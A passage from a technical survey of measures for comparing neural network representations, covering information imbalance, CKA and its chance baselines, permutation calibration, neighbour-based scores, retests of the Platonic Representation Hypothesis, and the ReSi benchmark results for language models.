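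Researchers have used such differences to compare models of different sizes and texts in different languages. "Information" has a narrow meaning here, though. A low imbalance from $A$ to $B$ shows that $A$'s closest neighbours are also close in $B$, but a high one doesn't show that $A$ lacks what $B$ contains. For example, layer X contains the event exactly, in its first coordinate, so a probe could read it without error. But each sentence's nearest neighbour in X describes the other event, so that neighbour has rank 2 or 3 in a cloud that contains only the event. If we break the tie at random, the imbalance from X to the event cloud averages 1.25, which is worse than chance.

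If the direction doesn't matter, we can average the two values. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) define similarity as

$$1 - \frac{\Delta(A\to B) + \Delta(B\to A)}{2},$$

which is 0 for independent clouds and close to 1 if the nearest neighbours coincide. For X and Y, it is 0. This is the measure behind the similarity of at least 0.7 between sentences and their syntax twins. In a sample of 2,098 sentences, a similarity of 0.7 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in one cloud is, on average, about the 315th nearest in the other. That is far better than chance, but the neighbourhoods are not the same.

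### Tests on artificial data

Acevedo and colleagues (2025) compared information imbalance with CKA, RSA and mutual nearest neighbours on artificial clouds of 2,500 points. In one test, they drew points $X$ with ten independent normal coordinates and made a degraded copy, $Y = BX + \text{noise}$. They raised the rank of the matrix $B$ in steps from 1, which preserves only one direction of $X$, to 10, which preserves all of them.

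All the measures detected the overall loss of similarity, but only information imbalance showed that $X$ predicts $Y$ better than $Y$ predicts $X$. The other three could not have shown this, because they are symmetric by definition. A fairer comparison would have included another asymmetric measure, such as linear regression. If $B$ has rank 3, regression from $Y$ can recover at most 30% of the variance in $X$, while regression from $X$ predicts $Y$ up to the noise. The researchers acknowledge that linear maps or stitching might capture the same asymmetry, and leave the comparison to future work.

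They also compared a cloud with a copy that kept only some of its coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the two clouds became gradually more similar by every measure as the copy kept more of them (information imbalance fell, and the others rose). With 100,000, CKA was already close to 1 when the copy kept only a small fraction of them, while the other measures still distinguished small fractions from large ones. Information imbalance was more sensitive than mutual nearest neighbours when the clouds shared few coordinates, and less sensitive when they shared many.

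CKA behaves this way because the diagonal of the tables dominates the score when a cloud has far more dimensions than points. If the copy keeps a tenth of the coordinates, uncorrected CKA should be about 0.32 in the cloud with 100 dimensions and 0.91 in the one with 100,000. Without the diagonal's contribution, both scores would be about 0.32. The test is therefore good evidence against uncorrected CKA on small samples, but not against comparing inner products in general.

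### Do neighbour measures give a clearer signal than CKA?

Acevedo and colleagues (2026) prefer neighbour measures because, they write, CKA gave very weak signals in high-dimensional settings. They cite four earlier studies for this claim. Of the three discussed here, some support it better than others.

Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to information imbalance on language models: RSA, linear CKA and an earlier version of neighbourhood overlap. Only CKA gave interpretable results, and these broadly agreed with information imbalance. They still preferred information imbalance because it assumes little about the shape of the cloud and distinguishes the two directions.

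In the translation study by Acevedo and colleagues (2025), information imbalance, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours all found the best match between English and Italian in the same central layers. For last-token vectors in the final layer, CKA fell to 0.059, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty with weak signals. But mutual nearest neighbours gave only 0.031 there, and their scales differ too much to show which measure detected more. CKA's clearest failure in the study was in the opposite direction, an implausibly high score for concatenated tokens in the first layers.

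The best support comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which used CKNNA to compare language models with image models. Better language models were more similar to the image models, and this trend strengthened as $k$ fell from 1,024 (the whole sample) towards small neighbourhoods. However, *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the analysis with mutual nearest neighbours on samples of up to a million image-text pairs, and the trend weakened as the sample grew.

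I would therefore use neighbour measures alongside CKA. The choice between them has so far made little difference to finding the layers where two clouds agree most, except for vectors with very many dimensions.

### What neighbour measures cost

A larger sample changes what counts as a near neighbour. Among 1,024 sentences, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, and may share little more than a topic. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001%, and two models will have the same ten only if they represent much finer distinctions in similar ways. The score can therefore fall even though neither model has changed. Scores are comparable only if the samples have the same size and similar content.

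Duplicates have the opposite effect. If every sentence appears twice in the sample, its nearest neighbour in any layer of any model is its own copy, and two models will seem to agree perfectly. Shuffling the pairing wouldn't expose the problem, because it separates the copies and the score drops to its chance level as usual. Near-duplicates, such as sentences that differ in one name, can have a milder version of the same effect. Cheng and colleagues sampled only distinct passages.

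The measure also needs a rule for breaking ties. *From Plato to Aristotle* includes a fixed rule in its definition of mutual nearest neighbours, which makes the score reproducible. But the rule shouldn't break ties by row number, for the reason given earlier.

The main drawback of neighbour measures is that they ignore the large-scale arrangement of the points. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the mutual nearest neighbours score stays the same as long as each point keeps the same set of neighbours, even if the rest of the geometry changes. In the example of the line and the ring, the score is nearly perfect although the ends of the line have met. If a layer gathers sentences into tight groups by grammatical pattern, neighbours within a group can't show whether the passive patterns lie near one another or are scattered among the active ones, which may be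 what a linguist most wants to know.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* proposes a companion score that compares the large-scale arrangement of two clouds. In each cloud, we link pairs of sentences in order of distance, starting with the closest pair, and skip any pair already connected through other links. This leaves $n-1$ links, some of which join distant groups. The score is the share of these links that the two clouds have in common. X and Y share two of their three links, however we break the ties, so they score 0.67. Like mutual nearest neighbours, this score depends only on which sentences are linked, not on how far apart they are.

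### The four sentences under every measure

Layers X and Y contain the same two properties and differ only in which property is larger. Their scores range from perfect agreement to complete disagreement because the measures treat size differently.

| Measure | Score for X and Y | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, PWCCA, SVCCA with a 99% cut | 1 | A linear map carries one layer exactly onto the other |
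| Procrustes, scaled squared distance | 0.4 (0 is a perfect match) | A gap remains after the best rotation |
| RSA with Euclidean distance, Pearson | −0.16 | The sizes of the distances agree slightly less than unrelated lists would |
| RSA with Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.50 | The order of the distances agrees in part, mainly on the farthest pairs |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | The dominant directions differ, and each sentence's similarity to itself raises the score |
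| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | 0 | No sentence keeps its nearest neighbour |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=2$ | 1 | Every sentence keeps its two nearest neighbours, in any order |
| CKNNA, $k=2$ | −1 | The layers give those two neighbours opposite similarities |
| Information imbalance with $2/n$, either direction | 1 (near 0 is a perfect match) | The nearest neighbour in one layer has an average rank in the other |
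| Symmetric similarity | 0 | Neither layer predicts the other's nearest neighbours better than chance |

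## What score two unrelated clouds would get

Layers X and Y have a linear CKA of 0.47 when their sentences are paired correctly. The average over all 24 ways of pairing the four sentences of X with the four of Y is 0.49, so 0.47 is not evidence that the layers agree. A measure's average score under random pairing is its chance baseline, and for several measures it is far from 0.

### How width raises CKA

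Take two clouds with $d_A$ and $d_B$ columns. All the columns are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the clouds have nothing in common. The true covariance between a column of $A$ and a column of $B$ is 0, but an estimate from $n$ sentences comes out a little above or below, with an average square of $1/(n-1)$. The numerator of CKA adds up these squares, so the errors can't cancel. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that for centred clouds the sum averages

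$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}, \qquad C = \frac{A^\top B}{n-1}.$$

If both clouds have the same width $d$, we can work out the denominator in the same way. The covariance table of a single cloud contains $d$ true variances of 1 and about $d^2$ estimation errors, so its squared size is roughly $d + d^2/(n-1)$. Dividing gives

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d + d^2/(n-1)} = \frac{d}{d+n-1}.$$

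Two unrelated clouds, each with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, would therefore score about 0.80. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation that also covers clouds of unequal width. The result is close to the geometric mean of the scores each width would get against an unrelated cloud of the same width. For widths of 768 and 4,096 it is 0.59, so a layer would look more similar to a wide model than to a narrow one even if it were unrelated to both.

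| Sentences | Chance CKA, 768 dimensions | Chance CKA, 4,096 dimensions | Chance mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

The CKA columns are calculations for isotropic clouds, which spread evenly in all directions. Real activations vary along fewer directions and score lower. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues give the exact average over all pairings for any two clouds:

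$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The participation ratio PR is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. In both X and Y it is $20^2/(16^2+4^2) \approx 1.47$, and $1.47/3$ gives the 0.49 above.

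The difference from the isotropic case can be very large. Parupudi found 41% of GPT-2's variance in one coordinate, which limits the participation ratio to about 6. Two unrelated clouds like this would have a chance CKA below 0.01 on 1,000 sentences, so a researcher can't infer the baseline from the model's width. The low baseline doesn't make the score trustworthy, because one coordinate determines most of it.

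Neighbour measures avoid the problem. If two clouds of $n$ sentences are unrelated, each of a sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours in one cloud has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among its $k$ nearest in the other. The expected share of neighbours in common is therefore $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 1,000 sentences. In simulations with random clouds, Gröger and colleagues found that RSA also stays near 0, while a similarity score based on Procrustes distance rises with width.

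### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 32-layer model and a 60-layer model have 1,920 pairs of layers to compare. If the chance scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest of 1,920 would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Two 12-layer models have only 144 pairs, and the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Deeper models can therefore look more similar just because there are more pairs to choose from.

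Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even for dependent scores, the expected excess grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

For neighbour measures, the excess is also small in absolute terms. With 1,000 sentences and $k = 10$, the standard deviation of a chance score is about 0.001 if the sentences contribute independently. The best of 1,920 pairs would then score around 0.013 instead of 0.010. The problem is bigger for CKA because its baseline differs from layer to layer. Taking the maximum favours the layer pairs with the highest baselines, so the effects of width and selection add up.

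### Calibrating a score by shuffling

A researcher can measure the baseline instead of deriving it. The procedure of Gröger and colleagues works for any similarity measure with a known maximum, here taken to be 1:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of one cloud at random and recompute the score. Repeat this $K$ times. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.
3. Put the $K$ shuffled scores and $s$ in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. For a significance level $\alpha$, the threshold $\tau$ is the entry at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up. With $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 191st of 201.
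4. Compute the p-value, $p = (1 + m)/(K+1)$, where $m$ is the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:
$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose each coordinate in one isotropic cloud has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in another. With unlimited data, their CKA would be $0.5^2 = 0.25$. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, it is about 0.85. Shuffling the pairings gives a baseline of about 0.80, and rescaling the score as $(0.85-0.80)/(1-0.80)$ recovers 0.25. Subtracting the baseline without rescaling would give only 0.05.

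In the running example, the p-value over all 24 pairings is 0.5, as it was for RSA. Four sentences are too few for any comparison to pass this test. Even if we compared X with a copy of itself, 4 of the 24 pairings would give a perfect score, so the p-value couldn't fall below 0.17.

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, we have to shuffle before taking the maximum. We draw one random order, apply it to every layer of the second model, recompute all 1,920 scores and keep the highest. Repeating this gives a baseline for the maximum. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score doesn't work, because about 5% of unrelated pairs, or 96 of 1,920, would exceed their own thresholds by chance. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this on simulated models with 2 to 128 unrelated layers. The maximum of separately calibrated scores rose with depth, but it stopped rising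 when they calibrated the maximum.

The procedure takes little compute for CKA, RSA and neighbour measures, because each shuffle only reorders tables already computed. On an old consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA. At that rate, 1,920 pairs would take less than a minute. CCA and Procrustes distance take much more compute because they need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

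### Correcting CKA directly

The diagonal entries, which compare each sentence with itself, raise CKA under every pairing. Bias-corrected (or debiased) CKA leaves them out. It replaces the overlap of the two tables with an estimate that Song and colleagues derived in 2012:

$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{S_K S_L}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right].$$

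Here $k_i$ and $l_i$ are the row sums without the diagonal, and $S_K$ and $S_L$ are the totals of those sums. The last two terms redo the centring using only pairs of different sentences. The corrected score is $\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)$ divided by $\sqrt{\text{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}_u(L,L)}$.

For X and Y, the three terms in the brackets are 28, 66.7 and −100, which sum to −5.3. The same calculation for each layer with itself gives 138.7. Bias-corrected CKA is therefore −0.04, compared with 0.47 before the correction. Negative values are normal for unrelated clouds. According to Shi and colleagues, the corrected score averages exactly 0 over all pairings, and its typical size at any width is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,000 sentences.

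Murphy and colleagues show that uncorrected CKA can mislead on real data. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Uncorrected CKA rose from layer to layer, and it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the scans. The correct pairing scored only slightly higher, so most of the rise was unrelated to which image a person had seen. Corrected CKA was 0 for the shuffled scans and slightly above 0 for the correctly paired ones.

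The correction makes unrelated clouds score about zero on average, but scores for related clouds are still biased, because correcting the numerator and denominator separately leaves a bias in their ratio. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Gröger and colleagues found that shuffling and the direct correction agree closely on simulated data. The direct correction is simpler for a single pair of layers, but shuffling also provides a p-value, can correct the maximum of several scores, and works for measures that have no correction formula.

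### Error bars

We can use a shuffle to check whether a score exceeds chance. Before claiming that layer 12 matches better than layer 15, we also need to know how much the score would change with another sample of sentences, which a shuffle doesn't measure. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw random halves of the sentences many times, recompute the score on each half and look at the spread. For scores that behave roughly like averages, the standard deviation across random halves estimates the standard error for the full sample.

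A smaller sample has a higher baseline, so the scores need correcting first. For example, going from 2,000 sentences to 1,000 raises the chance CKA of isotropic clouds with 4,096 dimensions from 0.67 to 0.80. The halves should also contain no repeated sentences, because duplicates would inflate neighbour agreement. The usual bootstrap produces duplicates because it draws with replacement.

If the sentences come in groups, such as the grammatical patterns of the syntax-twin study, each draw should keep or drop whole groups. Drawing individual sentences shows how the score varies within those patterns but gives little indication of how it would change with new patterns.

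Xiong and colleagues derive an error bound for a relative of CKA, the centered kernel distance (CKD). It measures the distance between the two centred tables, without the normalisation that makes CKA a ratio, and its square does have an unbiased estimator. For $M$ inputs, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled neurons, the variance of that estimator is at most

$$C\left(\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y},$$

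where $C$ depends on how extreme the activations can be. If the clouds clearly differ, the first term dominates, and halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs and neurons. If the clouds are nearly identical, doubling them is enough. The number of ways in which the inputs vary doesn't appear in the bound, so varied text doesn't in itself call for an astronomically large sample.

The bound has limits for language models because it treats neurons as a random sample, as in a brain recording, whereas we can read every coordinate of a residual stream. CKD also changes if we rescale one cloud, so vectors that only grow longer from layer to layer would count as different. The researchers recommend estimating the variance by resampling inputs and neurons together, but they warn that this fails when the distance is near 0 and suggest a permutation test in that case.

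### What shuffling leaves in

Shuffling breaks every connection between two clouds at once, so a score above the threshold shows that the clouds share something, which could be sentence length, vocabulary or final punctuation. If two layers arrange sentences by length and nothing else, the correct pairing will still score well above every shuffled one.

A restricted shuffle can test whether a particular property, such as sentence length, explains a score. To rule out length, we exchange only sentences with the same number of tokens. Length then contributes equally to the real and shuffled scores, so any remaining difference must come from something else.

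The two hypothetical layers described earlier group 2,098 sentences tightly by grammatical pattern but arrange the sentences within each group in unrelated ways. On average, 48% of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both layers. Shuffling all the sentences together gives a baseline of 0.5%, which makes the agreement look very strong. Shuffling only within each pattern gives a baseline of 48%, which shows that the layers agree on the pattern and nothing finer. This method needs several sentences in every group, and controlling for length, vocabulary and grammar together soon leaves too few sentences to shuffle.

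Groups of related texts can also make the p-value too small. The test assumes that if the clouds were unrelated, any text could have been paired with any other. Ten paragraphs from the same novel aren't independent, but an ordinary shuffle scatters them as if they were. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups, for example by exchanging whole blocks.

Similarity between models may also come from their design rather than their training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Shared input probably matters too, since sentences that share many words lie close together even in an untrained model. An uncorrected CKA could also be higher for untrained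 models because their vectors vary along more directions.

Gröger and colleagues got a different result when they passed the same Gaussian noise through unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, but calibrated CKA stayed at 0. Gaussian noise has no shared words or topics for a network to preserve, so the two results are compatible if untrained models mostly pass on similarities already in the text. An untrained copy of each model is therefore a useful second baseline alongside the shuffle.

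### Retesting the Platonic representation hypothesis

These corrections matter most for claims about models in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Its main evidence was that better language models share more nearest neighbours with image models. But more capable models are usually wider and deeper, and either greater width or greater depth can raise a similarity score by itself.

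Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 image models from five families, 204 pairs in all. They averaged the token vectors of each caption, then computed each measure for every pair of layers and kept the highest score for each pair of models. The ratio of dimensions to samples ranged from 0.19 to 8. For isotropic clouds of equal width, chance CKA would be 0.16 at a ratio of 0.19 and 0.89 at a ratio of 8.

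For each measure, they then correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibrating the maximum.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
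| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend largely disappears in the global measures but remains in neighbour agreement. Under a proposed weaker hypothesis, called "Aristotelian", models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the geometry as a whole. The pattern was the same for video models.

The evidence that images and captions become more similar as language models improve is weaker, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 remain. Images and captions still share some large-scale arrangement. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, and most had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow.

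*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to prefer neighbour measures. The paper trains small transformers on artificial languages with partly shared grammars. It uses information imbalance and reports that mutual nearest neighbours gives consistent results.

### Neighbours, links and distances

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models match in which points are neighbours but not in how far apart those points are. They base this on CKA with a very narrow kernel, where raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence, because such a kernel can leave each point similar only to itself, as it did in the running example.

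*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* provides a better test on the same 204 pairs. It starts from the neighbours that two models share and reduces the credit for each one according to how much its distance differs between the models, after putting both models on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log(D_A/D_B)|}{t}\right).$$

With a tolerance $t$ of 0.1, a neighbour whose distance differs by 10% counts for about 0.39. At that tolerance, the average calibrated score fell to 39% of its original value, and at 0.01 it fell to 6%. Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the raw score. A more informative result is that the score also rose less steeply with model capability as the rule became stricter.

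The same work disputes the claim that convergence is only local. It calibrated the companion score from the previous section, which measures the overlap between the minimal sets of links that connect all the points of each cloud. All 204 pairs remained significant, and the overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour agreement did. Across these pairs, overlap and neighbour agreement had a rank correlation of 0.968.

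Such a high correlation suggests that the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Shi and colleagues explain that the links always include the one from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the image–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the models shared. The remaining links, which join distant groups, agreed more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established. This score is therefore weak evidence of global convergence.

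### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also question the result for CKA. When we calibrate a maximum over layers, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the best score is 0.30 in a small model and 0.35 in a large one, both at layer pairs with a baseline of 0.05. Another layer pair has a baseline of 0.10 in the small model and 0.25 in the large one.

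| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Best raw score | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated against the highest baseline of any layer pair | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Calibrated at that layer pair, chosen in advance | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Calibrating the maximum reverses the order of the models because of layers that did not produce their best scores. In the original LLaMA family, this procedure changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. The researchers had predicted the drop from the effective dimensions of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and used the original study's preprocessing, the trend with language model size kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

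One result in the re-test doesn't fit their explanation. Bias-corrected CKA has a baseline of 0 at every layer pair, and shuffled scores with 1,024 samples are typically only about 0.0014 in magnitude. Calibrating its maximum should therefore hardly change the order of the models, yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Either the corrected scores differ very little between models, or something besides effective dimension removed the trend. Until someone resolves this, comparisons at layers chosen in advance are the safest evidence, because they avoid both the inflated maximum and the inflated threshold.

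### Larger samples and noisier training

A weakness of neighbour agreement is that it can depend on the size of the collection searched. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues searched for the neighbours of the same 1,024 image–caption pairs in increasingly large collections. For one image model and one language model with 3 billion parameters, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of input stayed stable as the collection grew.

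Chance can't explain the fall in the score. The chance baseline fell even faster, from about 0.01 to less than one in a million, so the ratio of the score to chance rose from 14 to about 12,000. Koepke and colleagues argue that this ratio is the wrong measure, since identical representations would agree at every level of detail. An overlap of 1% is far from that, even if it is very unlikely to occur by chance.

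When Koepke and colleagues let $k$ grow with the collection, always comparing the nearest 1%, agreement stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the local agreement that remained after calibration may reflect broad categories, such as cars or buildings. Shi and colleagues agree that a fixed $k$ tests finer distinctions in a larger collection, and they attribute the fall in agreement at fixed $k$ at least partly to this change of scale. The two groups disagree mainly about whether failing the finer test counts against convergence. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original test to newer language models, where the rise in agreement with model strength levelled off.

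The amount of training data can affect similarity too, and in this case the change is real. Umar and Laio trained pairs of identical small networks on separate samples from the same noisy rule. For networks with only linear operations, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} \ \text{ if } \alpha > 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha\,\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \ \text{ if } \alpha < 1,$$

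where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With equal amounts of signal and noise, the correlation is 0.17 at $\alpha = 0.5$, falls to 0 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and reaches 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.91 at $\alpha = 11$. The minimum comes where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example, noise included, so each network learns the accidents of its own sample.

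Cleaner data always made the networks more similar, and simulations with nonlinear networks and real classification tasks showed the same pattern. These networks are far smaller than any language model, so the numbers don't carry over. The results still suggest that two models could converge because their training data became cleaner or more plentiful, without either having found a uniquely correct description of the world. In the same experiments, networks that performed better on new data did not always have more similar representations.

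## Whether similarity scores track differences in behaviour

Calibration can show that two clouds agree more than expected by chance, but not whether that agreement matters for the models' behaviour. Researchers have studied this question by testing the measures on models with known differences and by working out mathematically what a score implies about the information a classifier can extract.

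### How to test a measure

There is no known right answer for how similar two layers are, so researchers need a substitute. One option is to create a known difference by training some models one way and some another, then check whether a measure rates models with the same training as more similar. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test works like this, with depth as the known difference. The other option is to compare outputs. A good measure should rate two models' layers as less similar if the models differ more in accuracy or give different outputs for more sentences.

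Differences in training and differences in output are both imperfect substitutes for differences in the layer under study. A difference in training may not produce a matching difference in that layer. Two models can also produce different outputs even if their point clouds match, because outputs depend on the final classifier as well as on the layer.

In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt were the first to test similarity measures against outputs, using the accuracy of probes to compare CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance. Their hardest test used copies of a medium-sized BERT trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), and measured accuracy on unusual sentences with antonyms or numbers. On this test, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) report in *From Layers to Networks* that the rank correlation between similarity scores and differences in accuracy was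 at most 0.24 for all three measures.

### The design of ReSi

The benchmark *ReSi* combines both kinds of test. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

| Test | What differs | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | random seed | give lower similarity where accuracies differ more |
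| Output | random seed | give lower similarity where predictions differ more |
| Random labels | share of training labels replaced at random | rate models from the same group as more similar |
| Shortcuts | how often an added feature gives away the label | rate models from the same group as more similar |
| Augmentation | how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs | rate models from the same group as more similar |
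| Layer order | depth within one model | rate nearby layers as more similar |

For the first two tests, the researchers trained ten models per architecture and dataset, which gives 45 pairs. The next three use groups of five models. All tests except the last compare only the final hidden layer.

The language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, a more recent model that processes text from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned them on two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

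In the shortcut test on SST-2, researchers trained groups of BERT models on sentences that each began with an extra token. The token matched the correct label in 55.8%, 88.9% or 100% of the training sentences, depending on the group. At 55.8%, relying on the token was no better than always guessing the more common label. The researchers then recorded the models' representations of test sentences with random tokens and confirmed that the groups behaved differently.

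### Results for language models

The table gives results for BERT on SST-2. The accuracy, output and layer-order columns contain Spearman correlations. The other three columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The random-label and shortcut tests each have three groups of five models, so 30 of the 105 pairs are two models from the same group. A measure that ranked pairs at random would score about 0.29.

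| Measure | Accuracy | Output | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, clouds scaled to equal size | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
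| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

No measure did best on every test. Neighbour measures were the best at detecting shortcuts and did well on the output test, but they barely distinguished models trained on random labels from the rest. PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but had the lowest output correlation of all 24 measures.

Sample size probably explains part of PWCCA's failure. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences and BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations must equal 1 for any two models. Only about a hundred can vary between pairs of models. SmolLM2's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, more than there are sentences, and Khandaita and Gerken report no PWCCA score for it.

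Preprocessing also affects the results. Leaving the clouds at their original sizes, instead of scaling them to equal size, raised the Procrustes score on random labels from 0.49 to 0.86. Cloud size apparently differs between models that learned the task and models that memorised random labels.

Small differences in the first two columns mean little. The 45 pairs come from only ten models, so they are not independent, and the same is true of the pairwise distances in RSA. If each model contributed a fixed amount to all of its pairs, the standard error of a correlation would be about 0.33, compared with 0.15 for 45 independent pairs.

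Linear CKA had the best overall rank across all the language tests, and *ReSi* recommends CKA or distance correlation for language models. This recommendation is based on averages, but results on individual tests can differ. For BERT on SST-2, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was about zero.

Khandaita and Gerken got different results with SmolLM2 on the same dataset. CKA's correlation was 0.48 with differences in accuracy and 0.52 with differences in output. The correlation between shared neighbours and differences in output was only 0.24, compared with 0.54 on BERT. So even among language models, a measure's performance on one model is a poor guide to its performance on another.

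Khandaita and Gerken also propose measures that combine several layers. They turn each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk between sentences, multiply the tables of several layers, and compare the products for two models. The version based on CKA correlated most strongly with accuracy for both BERT (0.43) and SmolLM2 (0.58). For SmolLM2's outputs, the version based on distance correlation had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the best existing measure. For BERT's outputs, an existing neighbour measure did better than both versions.

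These gains need confirmation on other models. Scores from layers spread across the whole network correlated best with differences in accuracy, while scores from the deepest layers correlated best with differences in outputs. If a researcher picks the layers after seeing which choice correlates best, some of the gain will come from that selection.

### Vision, graphs and model families

The ranking changes outside language. The Jaccard measure did best in vision, where CKA came eighth, and neighbour measures did best on graphs, where CKA came eleventh. Some tests were also much easier outside language. CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for the image classifier ResNet18 but hardly at all for BERT.

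Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, asked how well measures separate families of models. They compared 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they took the average similarity within families, subtracted the average similarity between families, and divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

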